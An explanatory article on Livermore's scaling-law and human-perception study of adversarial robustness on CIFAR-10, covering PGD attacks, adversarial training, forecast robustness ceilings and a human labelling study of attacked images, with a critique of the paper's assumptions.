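# Livermore's scaling-law and human-perception study of adversarial robustness

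## The CIFAR-10 robustness problem and the Livermore team

An image classifier is a program, now almost always a neural network, that assigns a label such as "horse" or "truck" to a picture. Since 2013 researchers have known that anyone who understands such a network can make it mislabel a picture by changing the pixels slightly. Adversarial robustness is a classifier's ability to keep producing the right label when pixels are changed this way. A decade of work has improved robustness but hasn't solved the problem, even on CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of colour photographs only 32 pixels on a side. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images in ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck.

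The best classifiers label almost 100% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly, but the best score under attack was 71% when four researchers at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (LLNL), a US national-security laboratory in California, set out to explain the gap. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained more than 200 networks on CIFAR-10-style images and forecast from the results that robustness would level off near 90%. They then labelled the attacked images that their best network misclassified.

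### Adversarial examples and the perturbation limit

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a model misclassifies it. LLNL gives the example of a CIFAR-10 photograph of a horse, which a model can label a dog after small changes to colour and texture. Brian Bartoldson attributes such errors to training on a finite set of horse pictures, which doesn't include all the slight variations of each one and so leaves gaps for an attacker to exploit. People who look at the strongly attacked version of this photograph also disagree with the label "horse", and the human half of the study examined images like it.

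The benchmark limits how much an attacker may change an image, since otherwise the attacker could replace it with a picture of something else. A computer stores each pixel as three numbers from 0 to 255, for red, green and blue. Under the CIFAR-10 rule, the attacker may change each number by at most 8, so a red value of 120 can become anything from 112 to 128. The change is written as a vector δ with one entry for each of the image's 3,072 numbers, and the rule is ‖δ‖∞ ≤ 8/255. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute value among the entries, and the limit is divided by 255 because networks usually take pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1.

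The rule limits the change to each number separately, so the attacker may change all 3,072 at once. Researchers use it as a proxy for changes that leave the picture showing the same object, but meeting the limit doesn't guarantee that.

Most work on this benchmark also assumes a white-box attacker, one who knows the model's design and all its weights. This attacker can calculate how each pixel value affects the model's error, while an outsider would have to guess. Researchers assume this much knowledge because a defence that depends on secrecy fails as soon as the model leaks.

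### Adversarial training

The main defence is adversarial training, which means attacking the training images afresh at every step and teaching the network on the attacked versions. Madry and colleagues gave it the form that the field still uses in 2017, as a minimisation wrapped around a maximisation:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\,\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le 8/255} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\right]$$

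Here x is an image and y its label, both drawn from the data distribution D, and f is the network with weights θ. The loss L grows as the network puts less probability on the right label. In the inner part of the formula, the attacker chooses the permitted change δ that raises the loss most, and training then finds the weights that minimize the average of these worst-case losses.

Nobody can solve the inner maximisation exactly for a deep network. Projected gradient descent (PGD) approximates it by starting from a random permitted change and repeating one small step:

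$$\delta_{t}=\mathrm{proj}\Big(\delta_{t-1}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{\delta}\, L(f_\theta(x+\delta_{t-1}),\,y)\big)\Big)$$

Take a red value that was 120 in the original image and stands at 127 after the random start. The attacker runs the image through the network, computes the loss, and works backwards to find its gradient, which shows whether raising this red value would raise or lower the loss. Suppose it would raise it. PGD keeps only the direction and moves the value by the step size α, which Bartoldson and colleagues set at 2/255, so 127 becomes 129. That is 9 steps from the original, one too many, and the projection ("proj") pulls it back to 128. Every other number in the image moves at the same time, up or down, and then the attacker computes a new gradient at the new image and goes again. Ten steps of 2 add up to 20, while the permitted range is only 16 wide, so a value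 can cross from one edge of the range to the other if the gradient keeps pointing that way. (The word "descent" is there because climbing the loss is the same as descending its negative.)

A network trained only on attacked images tends to lose accuracy on clean ones. The Livermore team therefore used the TRADES loss, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2019. It is the ordinary loss on the clean image plus a penalty, weighted by β, for any difference between the network's outputs on the clean and attacked versions.

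Adversarial training takes a lot of compute, which can be measured in forward passes, each a single run of an image through the network. An ordinary training iteration takes the equivalent of three: one forward pass, and a backward pass equivalent to about two because it computes gradients both for the weights and for the signals passing between layers. In adversarial training, each PGD step takes a forward pass and a backward pass equivalent to about one, because the attack needs gradients for the image but not for the weights. Ten steps therefore take 20. One more forward pass records the network's output on the clean image, which the TRADES version of the attack uses as its reference. The TRADES loss then takes two forward passes, one on the clean image and one on the attacked image, and a backward pass through both, equivalent to four. The total is 27, nine times as much as ordinary training.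 Bartoldson and colleagues note that tidier code could save one forward pass, a small reduction.

### How researchers keep score

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a model still classifies correctly under attack, so a weak attack makes a defence look stronger than it is. Croce and Hein released AutoAttack in 2020 as a strong standard test. It runs four different attacks, including improved versions of PGD, and counts an image as correct only if the model withstands all four. A plain 40-step PGD attack takes much less compute and produces scores about one percentage point higher.

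RobustBench, a public leaderboard that Croce and colleagues started the same year, ranks models by robust accuracy. Four published defences in its lower rows classify roughly 90% of clean images correctly but score below 2% under AutoAttack, which shows why a common test was necessary.

AutoAttack can overestimate a model's robustness, so RobustBench also records a "best known" robust accuracy for each model, which falls when someone finds a stronger attack. One 2021 defence based on differential equations scored 71.28% under AutoAttack, but its score fell to 64.20% when attacks built against its underlying network were added. If the higher figure had held, the field would have passed 71% two years earlier than it did.

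The leaderboard's history effectively begins with the network that Madry and colleagues presented in 2018. Carmon and colleagues made the next big improvement in 2019 by adding more real photographs to the training set. Gowal and colleagues in 2020, and Rebuffi and colleagues in 2021, improved on that result with extra photographs and larger networks. Wang and colleagues took the record in 2023 using 50 million synthetic images. Later that year, Peng and colleagues narrowly beat them with the same number of synthetic images by modifying the network's architecture.

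| Model | Year | Clean accuracy | Best known robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, no defence | – | 94.78% | 0.00% |
| Madry and colleagues | 2018 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Carmon and colleagues | 2019 | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| Gowal and colleagues | 2020 | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| Rebuffi and colleagues | 2021 | 92.23% | 66.56% |
| Wang and colleagues | 2023 | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| Peng and colleagues | 2023 | 93.27% | 71.07% |

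AutoAttack did not yet exist in 2018 and 2019, so the scores for those years were measured later. Early robust networks were less accurate on clean images than standard networks, but most of that gap had closed by 2023. Accuracy under attack rose by more than 15 points between the first two robust models, then by only about 5 points between October 2020 and the end of 2023. The 2023 networks still mislabelled nearly three in ten attacked images.

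### Synthetic images and their quality

Wang and colleagues used 50 million synthetic images, a thousand times as many as are in CIFAR-10's training set. The images came from a generative model, a network that learns from real CIFAR-10 pictures to produce similar ones. Adversarial training benefits a great deal from more data, and synthetic images provide it without the need to collect more photographs. But their quality varies, and the classifier may learn little from a blurry or garbled image of a frog.

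The usual measure of that quality is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which Heusel and colleagues proposed in 2017. To compute it, researchers run a batch of real images and a batch of generated ones through Inception, an image-recognition network, and record the list of numbers with which the network represents each image. They then compare the two batches by the averages of these numbers, how much the numbers vary, and how they vary together. A lower FID means a closer match, and zero means that the two batches agree on all these statistics. Because FID compares whole batches, a low score doesn't guarantee that any particular synthetic image of a frog looks like a frog. Wang and colleagues found that a lower FID went with better robustness, so the Livermore team varied and measured data quality along with the amount of data and the size of the network.

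### Scaling laws

A scaling law is an equation, fitted to many training runs, that predicts a model's performance from its size, its data and the computing power spent on it. The best-known example comes from language models. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted an equation of this form:

$$L(N, D) = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

N is the number of parameters (the model's adjustable weights), D is the amount of training data, and the other letters are constants that the researchers estimate from the runs. (α and β here are unrelated to the PGD step size and the TRADES weight.) A larger model shrinks the left-hand term, and more data shrinks the middle one. E is the irreducible loss, which stays the same however large N and D become. Because of E, an equation fitted to affordable runs can imply a limit on performance even for runs that are too expensive to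 carry out.

The same equation can be used to divide a compute budget between model size and data. Training an ordinary language model takes about 6 × N × D floating-point operations (FLOPs), the usual measure of training compute, so doubling the model size at a fixed budget means halving the data. The compute-optimal split is the one with the lowest predicted loss. When α and β are about equal, the best N and the best D both grow as the square root of the budget, so with four times the compute, the best model should be twice as large and trained on twice as much data.

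Hoffmann and colleagues found roughly this, which implied that the large language models of the time were too big for the amount of text they had trained on. They tested the conclusion with Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. It outperformed DeepMind's earlier 280-billion-parameter Gopher with about the same training compute because it had trained on over four times as much text.

Nobody had worked out a comparable rule for adversarial training that took data quality into account. Earlier record-holders had found that larger networks and larger datasets helped, but LLNL describes that evidence as anecdotal, and Bartoldson points out that larger models could have turned out less robust, since they may have more vulnerabilities. Choosing the right model size matters because each iteration of adversarial training takes nine times as much computing as an ordinary one, so a bad choice wastes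 a lot of it.

### The authors and their reasons

Brian Bartoldson, James Diffenderfer, Konstantinos Parasyris and Bhavya Kailkhura, all of Livermore, wrote the paper. LLNL's *conference paper illuminates neural image compression* lists Diffenderfer and Kailkhura as researchers at the laboratory's Center for Applied Scientific Computing. A speaker biography, LLVM's *Konstantinos Parasyris*, places Parasyris there too, working on compilers and on software that runs programs efficiently on graphics processors. Kailkhura leads the "Safe and Responsible AI" area of Livermore's Data Science Institute, according to LLNL's *Shaping the future of responsible AI for national security and scientific discovery*, and did doctoral work on making reliable decisions from data that is partly corrupt or deliberately deceptive.

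Livermore funded the study through its Laboratory Directed Research and Development program, which pays for research of the lab's own choosing. The Energy Department's record of the accompanying software, Bartoldson (2024), *Adversarial Robustness Limits*, lists the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency responsible for the US nuclear stockpile, as sponsor. The software extends code by Wang and colleagues, whose record the Livermore team set out to beat.

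LLNL, a nuclear weapons laboratory, cares about robustness on small images of things like frogs because it considers many of its own applications "high regret", meaning that a wrong decision can endanger people or cost a great deal. *Assured and robust…or bust* (Hyland, 2022) gives two examples, recognising life-or-death risks to military personnel and researching materials for maintaining the stockpile. In LLNL's article on the paper, Bartoldson gives the example of a model trained to withhold information that would help someone build a weapon, and an attacker who eventually gets the model to reveal it.

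Bartoldson and colleagues treat CIFAR-10 as the easy case. They argue that if a decade of effort has not produced robust classifiers for ten classes of tiny photographs, making much larger general-purpose models robust may be impractical or even impossible. The argument is suggestive at best, since manipulating a chatbot's output is a different problem from changing pixel values, and the team ran no attacks on language models. But the lack of a solution for an easy case still needs explaining, and the team asks, "Why is the CIFAR10 adversarial robustness problem unsolved?"

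The team first considered lack of scale as an explanation. The networks at the top of the leaderboard may have been too small, trained on too few images, or trained with a poor split of compute between model size and data. This explanation can be tested, but doing so takes many training runs.

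## The training experiments and the forecast of a ceiling

To test whether a lack of scale explained the gap, Bartoldson and colleagues did 238 training runs, using over 10²² FLOPs in total. They varied the network size and the number and quality of training images. They took most of the rest of the recipe from the 2023 record holder, *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2023). Its model beat the best earlier model trained without extra photographs by 4.58 points. The paper's main change was to use a newer image generator, with an FID of 1.97 instead of 3.17.

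### The grid of runs

The Livermore team trained eight WideResNets, a common family of image classifiers, ranging from 6 million to 316 million parameters. All the training images in these runs were synthetic, made by generators that turn random noise into a picture over a number of steps. Fewer steps produce a cruder picture, so the team could deliberately lower the quality by running one generator, EDM, for only five or six steps. PFGM++ is a related method, and DG (Discriminator Guidance) adds a second network that steers the generator towards realistic pictures.

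| Generator | Steps | FID | Largest training set |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDM | 5 | 35.54 | 30 million |
| EDM | 6 | 14.26 | 30 million |
| EDM | 7 | 6.79 | 100 million |
| EDM | 10 | 2.48 | 30 million |
| EDM | 20 | 1.82 | 100 million |
| PFGM++ | 18 | 1.76 | 100 million |
| DG | 20 | 1.65 | 100 million |

Every generator supplied training sets of 5, 10 and 30 million images, and the four with 100 million images also supplied sets of 70 and 100 million. Pairing eight networks with these 29 sets gives 232 combinations, which account for nearly all of the runs.

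Each network saw each image about once, so the size of the training set also measures how many different images the network learned from. Some images were repeated because jobs stopped every 12 hours and restarted with a fresh shuffle. The team compared runs with and without repeats and found no notable difference.

After training, the team attacked the CIFAR-10 test images with 40 steps of PGD and recorded the accuracy and the TRADES loss (β = 5), which reflects performance on both clean and attacked images. All three scaling laws predict this loss, which the team later converts to accuracy.

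### Three ways to fit the results

Approach 1 is the simplest. For one generator at a time, the team plotted loss against training compute for every run and traced the lowest loss that any run reached at each level of compute. They noted which model size and data size achieved it, then fitted power laws to show how the best sizes grow with the budget:

$$N^* \propto \text{FLOPs}^{\,a}, \qquad D^* \propto \text{FLOPs}^{\,b}$$

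With the lowest-quality images (FID 35.54), the exponents a and b were 0.73 and 0.27. Given ten times the compute, the best network would be about 5.4 times as large but would train on only 1.9 times as many images, since additional poor images help little. With PFGM++ images (FID 1.76), the exponents were 0.56 and 0.43, so the best network would be 3.6 times as large and would train on 2.7 times as many images. Better data therefore moves the best split closer to equal growth in network size and data, the split Hoffmann and colleagues found for language models.

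Approach 1 needs a separate fit for each generator and can't predict what would happen with better images than any that the team had. Approach 2 addresses this by taking the equation from the language-model work and letting two of its constants depend on FID:

$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B'}{D^{\beta}} + E', \qquad B' = B\,(1+\text{FID})^{\zeta}, \qquad E' = E\,(1+\text{FID})^{\epsilon}$$

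The team first fitted five constants to the DG runs: A = 6.69, B = 9.89, E = 0.48, α = 0.24 and β = 0.23. Holding these fixed, they fitted the two quality exponents to EDM runs with 7, 10 and 20 steps, and got ε = 0.16 and ζ = −0.28. Because ε is positive, worse images raise the irreducible loss, E′. They also shrink the part of the loss that more data can remove, because ζ is negative. At an FID of zero, both corrections vanish and the equation becomes the ordinary scaling law with E = 0.48.

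This fit accurately predicted the losses of runs on two held-out generators, PFGM++ and six-step EDM, but it did poorly when the team included the five-step images.

Approach 3 handles those images with a more complicated formula:

$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \left(\frac{B}{D} + (Q\cdot\text{FID})^{\kappa/\beta}\right)^{\beta} + E + \epsilon\,\log(1+\text{FID})$$

In the large bracket, B/D shrinks as the training set grows, while the other term depends only on image quality. Once B/D is the smaller term, adding images of the same quality barely helps. This is how the formula represents overfitting, in which a network learns the peculiarities of its synthetic images. Overfitting sets in at a smaller training set size when the images are poor. The fitted values were A = 6.0, B = 7000, E = 0.52, Q = 0.007, α = 0.24, β = 0.22, κ = 0.6 and ε = 0.04.

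For perfect data, Approaches 2 and 3 give nearly the same rule for dividing compute between model and data. The exponents are 0.48 for the model and 0.52 for data in Approach 2, and 0.47 and 0.53 in Approach 3.

### A worked example

The team's best network had 366 million parameters and trained on 500 million images. The following calculation, which isn't in the paper, applies Approach 2 to this network using the paper's rounded constants and an assumed FID of 1.65.

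- Model size: 6.69 ÷ (366 million)^0.24 ≈ 0.059
- Data: B′ is 9.89 × 2.65^−0.28 ≈ 7.53, and 7.53 ÷ (500 million)^0.23 ≈ 0.075
- Irreducible loss: 0.48 × 2.65^0.16 ≈ 0.561

The total is 0.695. To turn losses into accuracies, Bartoldson and colleagues drew a straight line through the results of the DG runs:

$$\text{accuracy} = 1.2575 - 0.7496 \times \text{loss}$$

A loss of 0.695 gives a predicted accuracy of about 73.7%, and the network scored 73.71% under AutoAttack. The method is less precise than this match suggests. The line predicts accuracy under the 40-step PGD attack, which is about a point higher than accuracy under AutoAttack, so the network did about a point better than the equation implies. The formula also raises very large numbers to small powers, which magnifies rounding errors. In this example, the digits lost to rounding could shift the answer by nearly two points in either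 direction. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, found the same problem in the language-model equation, where rounding one exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28 inflated the data term by about 13%.

Most of the predicted loss is irreducible. With DG-quality images, an infinitely large network and unlimited data would remove only 0.134 of the 0.695.

### The models built on this advice

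The equations also show how to divide a compute budget. Training one of these networks takes about 7,822 × N × D FLOPs, compared with 6 × N × D for a language model. Part of the difference is the computation needed to attack every training image. The rest is because an image network applies each weight at many positions in an image.

The 2023 record holder was too large for its compute budget according to all three approaches. It had 267 million parameters, while the best size for that budget, calculated from the rounded Approach 2 constants, was about 93 million. The team trained a network with 79 million parameters on the same budget, and it scored 71.59% under AutoAttack, compared with 70.69% for the old record. LLNL describes the new network as three times smaller and trained on three times more data.

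| Model | Robust accuracy (AutoAttack) | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, 267 million parameters | 70.69% | 93.25% |
| Livermore, 79 million parameters | 71.59% | 93.11% |
| Livermore, synthetic images only | 71.7% | 93.27% |
| Livermore's best, 366 million parameters | 73.71% | 93.68% |

A gain of 0.9 points is small but probably not due to chance. When Wang and colleagues trained a smaller network five times with the same settings, its robust accuracy varied by only about 0.12 points. The Livermore team also found a setup that matched the old record with 20% less training compute.

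Like the earlier record holders, most of these models trained on a mix of real and synthetic images, with one real CIFAR-10 photograph for every seven synthetic images. The exception trained only on 300 million synthetic images and still beat the old record. The best model used about seven times as much compute as the old record holder. Its 500 million training images included repeats, because the team had 300 million unique images, 100 million from each of the three best generators, and went through them between one and a half and two times.

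Someone who plans to use a classifier many times may prefer one smaller than the compute-optimal size, because it takes less compute to run. Bartoldson and colleagues calculate that halving the optimal model size adds only about 10% to the training compute. The smaller network needs about 2.2 times as many images to reach the same loss, but each image takes half as much compute.

### The 90% ceiling

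Approach 2 gives a forecast ceiling when N and D grow without limit, which leaves only the irreducible loss. With perfect images that loss is 0.48, which the linear conversion from loss to accuracy puts at 89.8%, or about 90% as reported in the paper.

The same conversion gives lower ceilings for other versions of the forecast. These figures are calculations from the rounded constants, and the paper states only the first:

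| Fit | Image quality | Remaining loss | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approach 2 | Perfect (FID 0) | 0.48 | about 90% |
| Approach 3 | Perfect (FID 0) | 0.52 | about 87% |
| Approach 2 | DG (FID 1.65) | 0.56 | about 84% |
| Approach 3 | DG (FID 1.65) | 0.63 | about 79% |

The figure in the last row is so low because, in Approach 3, imperfect images add a loss of about 0.07 to the ordinary irreducible loss, and using more of them cannot remove it. Ninety percent is therefore the most optimistic of the four ceilings. It assumes a generator whose images match CIFAR-10 perfectly as measured by FID. For the best generator the team had, the two equations give a limit 6 to 11 points lower.

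Even with perfect images, robustness approaches the ceiling slowly. In Approach 2, each tenfold increase in compute removes only about a quarter of the remaining removable loss. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching human performance, which they put at around 90%, would take roughly 10³⁰ FLOPs. They equate this to 25,000 H100 or MI300 chips, the leading AI processors of the time, running for 3,000 years, or 75 million GPU-years. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put all the AI computing capacity sold up to its release at the equivalent of more than 15 million H100s. Fifteen million H100s would take five years to supply the compute needed to reach human performance. The largest training run listed by Epoch AI, for the language model Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOPs, one two-thousandth of the compute estimated for human performance.

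With the rounded constants, the best use of 10³⁰ FLOPs is to train a network of about 2.8 trillion parameters on 45 trillion perfect images of 32 by 32 pixels, with a predicted accuracy of 88.7%. The team's more exact estimate of human accuracy is 90.46%, slightly above the equation's ceiling, so no amount of compute would quite reach it. 10³⁰ FLOPs is better understood as the compute needed to get close to human accuracy.

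### How far the forecast can be trusted

The team tested the advice on model size directly by training the recommended networks, which beat the old record. But the best of those networks used only about six times as much compute as the largest run on the 29 training sets. An estimate at 10³⁰ FLOPs requires extrapolating to about four billion times the compute of that largest run.

The forecast also depends on the choice of equation. Approaches 2 and 3 include a constant for irreducible loss, while Approach 1 is a plain power law whose predicted loss keeps falling towards zero. At 10²⁵ FLOPs with PFGM++ images, Approach 1 predicts a loss of 0.50, below the irreducible loss of 0.56 that Approach 2 estimates for the same images. Converted to accuracy, the predictions are 88% for Approach 1, 80% for Approach 2 and 79% for Approach 3. The three approaches roughly agree on how to split compute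 but disagree on whether there is a ceiling, though Bartoldson and colleagues present all three as reaching similar conclusions. The evidence for a ceiling is that the equations with a constant fit the runs well and that the fitted constant is well above zero.

The same equation, fitted to the same data, can give very different forecasts. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) studied the same five-constant formula and standard fitting method on four published sets of training runs, none of them Livermore's. For each set, they looked for other constants that matched the data at least as well as those from the standard method. When they extended these fits to 300 times the largest training compute, the compute needed for a given loss differed by a factor of between 14 and 146. Livermore's paper extrapolates much further and gives one value for each constant, with no range of uncertainty.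 An error of 0.04 in E, the difference between the values from Approaches 2 and 3, moves the ceiling by three points.

There is also some reason to doubt the Approach 3 fit. The fitting program starts from many trial values and adjusts them until the error stops shrinking. Besiroglu and colleagues found that in the original language-model study this program had stopped too early, so the constants didn't fit the data as well as they should have. Their own fit to 240 reconstructed runs raised the irreducible loss from 1.69 to 1.82. In Livermore's Approach 3, the final values of A, B and κ are identical, as printed, to values on the starting list. Good starting guesses and rounding could explain the match, but so could a program that hardly moved the values.

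The forecast ceiling also extrapolates to perfect images, which would have an FID of zero. The best generator used in any run had an FID of 1.65, and the team fitted the quality exponents to images with FIDs between 1.82 and 6.79. The team held back two generators to test the fit. Six-step EDM produced much worse images, and PFGM++, with an FID of 1.76, produced images about as good as the best. Moving from an FID of 1.65 to zero accounts for six points of the forecast ceiling.

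The conversion from loss to accuracy adds uncertainty. The line fits the observed DG runs very well (R² = 0.98), but the equation implies that the best of those runs had losses of about 0.73, and the ceiling requires extending the line to 0.48. The relationship can't stay linear at all losses, because the line reaches 100% accuracy at a loss of 0.34 and exceeds it below that. If the relationship starts to curve before the loss falls to 0.48, the ceiling changes even if the predicted loss is right. The ceiling is also for accuracy under PGD, and would be about 89% under AutoAttack if the usual one-point difference still holds.

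The team fitted Approaches 2 and 3 without networks of fewer than 100 million parameters that had trained on more than 10 million images with an FID below 10, because such small networks did worse than the equations predicted. This removed 12 of the 40 DG runs from the main Approach 2 fit. The omission has little effect on the forecast. When the team refitted Approach 2 with the small networks included, E rose only from 0.48 to 0.49, which lowers the ceiling to 89%. The excluded range includes the 79-million-parameter network that beat the old record.

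Finally, all the runs used WideResNets and one version of adversarial training. A different architecture or training method could have a lower irreducible loss, and the experiments can't show how much lower. Bartoldson and colleagues partly accept this by calling for better architectures and more efficient training algorithms. But they also write in their abstract that "perfect robustness is impossible", which a curve fitted to one family of networks can't establish. The team recognised that the irreducible loss might come from a flaw in the scaling laws or from the attacked images themselves, so they examined the images their best network had got wrong.

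## What people saw in the attacked images

The team's best network misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 test images under AutoAttack. Researchers rely on the perturbation limit to keep the object recognisable, so people should have been able to name the object in nearly all of these images. Bartoldson and colleagues checked this with four labellers: three members of the team and GPT-4, an OpenAI model that accepts images as well as text.

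### The labelling experiment

The three people worked at home or in the office over several days, in batches of 100 images. A web page showed them an attacked image and a running score, and they chose one of the ten classes and rated their confidence as low or high. They then did the same for the clean version, so each person labelled 5,258 images in all. Their only training was short instructions, which explained, for example, that a pickup truck counts as neither an automobile nor a truck. They knew they were looking at attacked images because the heading read "Guess the perturbed image!"

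GPT-4 labelled only the attacked images. Its prompt listed the ten classes and asked for a class and a confidence rating, but didn't mention attacks. In a trial on some of the images, a prompt that warned of attacks improved its accuracy by only about 5%.

On average, the people labelled about 64% of the attacked images correctly. This was 25% below their accuracy on the clean versions, and each person's accuracy fell by at least 21%. GPT-4 got 1,160 images right, or 44%.

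People made mistakes on the clean versions too. If the 25% is a difference in percentage points, the average person mislabelled about 11% of them, or roughly 300 images. The network also mislabels 632 test images without any attack, and those count among its 2,629 failures.

### How the team reached 90.46%

The people labelled only the images that had fooled the network. To get a score for the whole test set, the team assumed that people would correctly label all 7,371 attacked images that the network got right. The average person got about 1,675 of the others right:

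$$\frac{7{,}371 + 1{,}675}{10{,}000} \approx 90.46\%$$

The same calculation for GPT-4, with 1,160 in place of 1,675, gives 85.31%.

Bartoldson and colleagues call the human figure an upper bound because it counts all 7,371 images as correct, and people would probably misread some of them. If people misread 2% of those images, the human score would drop to about 89%. Counting them all as correct also guarantees a high score, since someone who guessed at random on the other 2,629 images would still get about 76%.

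The figure also favors people because the attacks targeted the network. Nobody can compute such an attack against a human brain, but if someone could, people would presumably make more mistakes. The figures measure how often the right class is still visible in images made to fool this network, and the team acknowledges that they don't measure how people would perform if they were the target.

### Invalid images

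To identify the images that no longer showed the labelled object, the team counted an image as valid if at least two of the four labellers chose the original label, or if one chose it with high confidence. A single correct answer given without high confidence wasn't enough, because people who weren't confident were often right anyway, sometimes by luck. By this rule, 1,902 images were valid and 727 were invalid.

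For 39% of the invalid images, or about 284, most of the people chose the same wrong class as the network. The team calls these images "deceptive". After the attack, the horse photograph looks like a dog, and in another image a cat looks like a bird. The attacks do this by altering edges, textures and colours.

The other 61%, about 443 images, are "ambiguous". The original object looks warped or is hard to make out, and no other object clearly replaces it. One labeller described an attack as "blurring part of the object/class into the background". After the weaker ten-step attack that the team used in training, people could see the horse photograph as a horse, a dog or a mixture of the two. Some training images may therefore have labels that no longer fit, and the team suggests removing them.

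The 727 invalid images make up 7.3% of the test set. LLNL says the original label no longer fits 10% of the attacked images, but that figure is closer to the average person's error rate, which also includes mistakes on valid images. Based on the published percentages, the average person made about 954 errors on the attacked images, 328 of them on images the team counts as valid. Invalid images therefore account for only about two-thirds of the human errors, although the paper's abstract attributes the limit on human accuracy to them.

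The count of 727 invalid images depends on the rule the team used. If the team had required a majority of labellers to be right, it would have found at least as many invalid images. The rule also ignores how people labelled the clean versions, so it can count a photograph as invalid even if people couldn't recognise what it showed before the attack.

Bartoldson and colleagues call the study small-scale and list its use of only three people as a limitation. To collect more answers, they put some of the images online in the *Human Perception Robustness Quiz*. Visitors label the attacked and then the clean version of 25 images, and the quiz adds their scores to running averages. The quiz includes people from outside the team, but its introduction says that such images trick humans and shows the horse that looks like a dog. This could make visitors more suspicious of what they see, or more ready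 to see the wrong animal.

### The revised benchmark

The team proposes removing the invalid images from the benchmark, which would leave 9,273. The human score again assumes that people would correctly classify every image that the network did.

| | All 10,000 images | Without the 727 invalid images |
|---|---|---|
| Livermore's best network | 73.71% | 79.49% |
| Network's correct answers plus the average person's | 90.46% | 96.46% |
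| Difference | 16.75 points | 16.97 points |

Removing the invalid images raises the network's score by almost six points. The removal could only raise the score, because the team didn't look for invalid images among the 7,371 that the network classified correctly. The difference between the network and people stays at about 17 points.

The list of 727 images isn't a fair test for other networks. An attack produces a different picture for each network it targets, so an image that became unreadable in an attack on Livermore's network might stay readable in an attack on another. Another network that withstood attacks on some of the 727 would lose credit for them. For a fair benchmark, people would have to label the attacked images separately for each network.

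Bartoldson and colleagues argue that the better solution is to design attacks that leave the object recognisable, which researchers can check by showing the attacked images to people. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025), six people labelled photographs covered with geometric patterns and scored above 93% at every level of difficulty, while many of the networks did much worse. These patterns are not bound by the 8/255 limit, so they test a different sort of robustness.

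### Comparing the two figures near 90%

The human score of 90.46% is very close to the forecast ceiling of about 90%, but the two figures measure different things. The forecast is for a hypothetical network under attacks designed against it. The human score measures how well people recognize images designed to fool an existing network. Bartoldson and colleagues present the two figures as consistent, and LLNL describes the human study as corroborating the forecast.

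The forecast and the human score would reflect the same limit if attacks on the hypothetical network made about 10% of images unreadable to people, and the network failed on exactly those images. Nobody can test this without building the network. Both figures are also uncertain, since the forecast changes with the choice of equation and the human score depends on an untested assumption about 7,371 images. Their close match could easily be a coincidence.

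The human score also depends on which network the attacker targets. Attacks on undefended networks have little effect on people, so repeating the experiment with one would probably give a score close to human accuracy on clean images. The 90.46% score is therefore not a fixed limit of CIFAR-10 or of the 8/255 rule.

The team reasons that networks, like people, can classify invalid images correctly only by chance. But an image that people can't read may still contain information that a network can use. In *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, Borji (2026) made large, visible changes to images that made them hard for people to recognize but preserved the network's correct answer. On CIFAR-10, the network's accuracy stayed at 100%, while that of a separate recognition model, used as a stand-in for a person, fell to about 49%. A pilot with five people also found the gap. These results show that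 networks don't necessarily share people's limits. But Borji designed the changes to keep the network right, so the results don't show that any network could classify Livermore's 727 images.

The human study better supports the more modest claim that some attacks within the 8/255 limit change what people see, so a score of 100% against the original labels is the wrong target. The clearest evidence is the deceptive images, which make up about 2.8% of the test set.

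### Earlier evidence that attacks can fool people

People can usually notice changes within the benchmark's limit, although researchers often describe them as imperceptible. In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025), observers recognised altered images as altered more than 80% of the time at 8/255. Earlier experiments had directly tested whether people misread the object, which is different from noticing a change.

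In 2018, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues showed attacked photographs to 38 people for about 63 to 71 milliseconds in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*. The photographs came from ImageNet, a large set of higher-resolution images, and the attacks targeted ten networks at once. Each pixel value could change by up to 32 steps, four times the CIFAR-10 limit. Viewers chose between two classes, such as cat and dog, and made more mistakes on the attacked images than on clean ones.

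The researchers also tested whether the changes had simply made the pictures harder to see. They turned each pattern of changes upside down before adding it to the photograph, which caused fewer mistakes. In another test, neither of the two answers was correct. For example, viewers might see an airplane altered to resemble a dog and have to choose between cat and dog. They picked the class the attacker had targeted more often than chance. People with unlimited time generally still saw the original object.

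Attacks on robust networks affect people much more than attacks on ordinary networks do. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, recruited 119 people online to sort pictures into nine animal categories. When attacks on an adversarially trained network made the largest image changes in the study's main range, about 90% of people's answers differed from the original category. Attacks of the same size on an ordinary network had very little effect. Viewers saw each picture for 200 milliseconds, but results were similar for viewing times between 100 and 800 milliseconds.

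The changes to the attacked images averaged about 20 steps per pixel value (as a root mean square), while the CIFAR-10 benchmark allows a maximum of 8. People were still more robust than the network, since it took a change about twice as large to disrupt their answers to the same degree.

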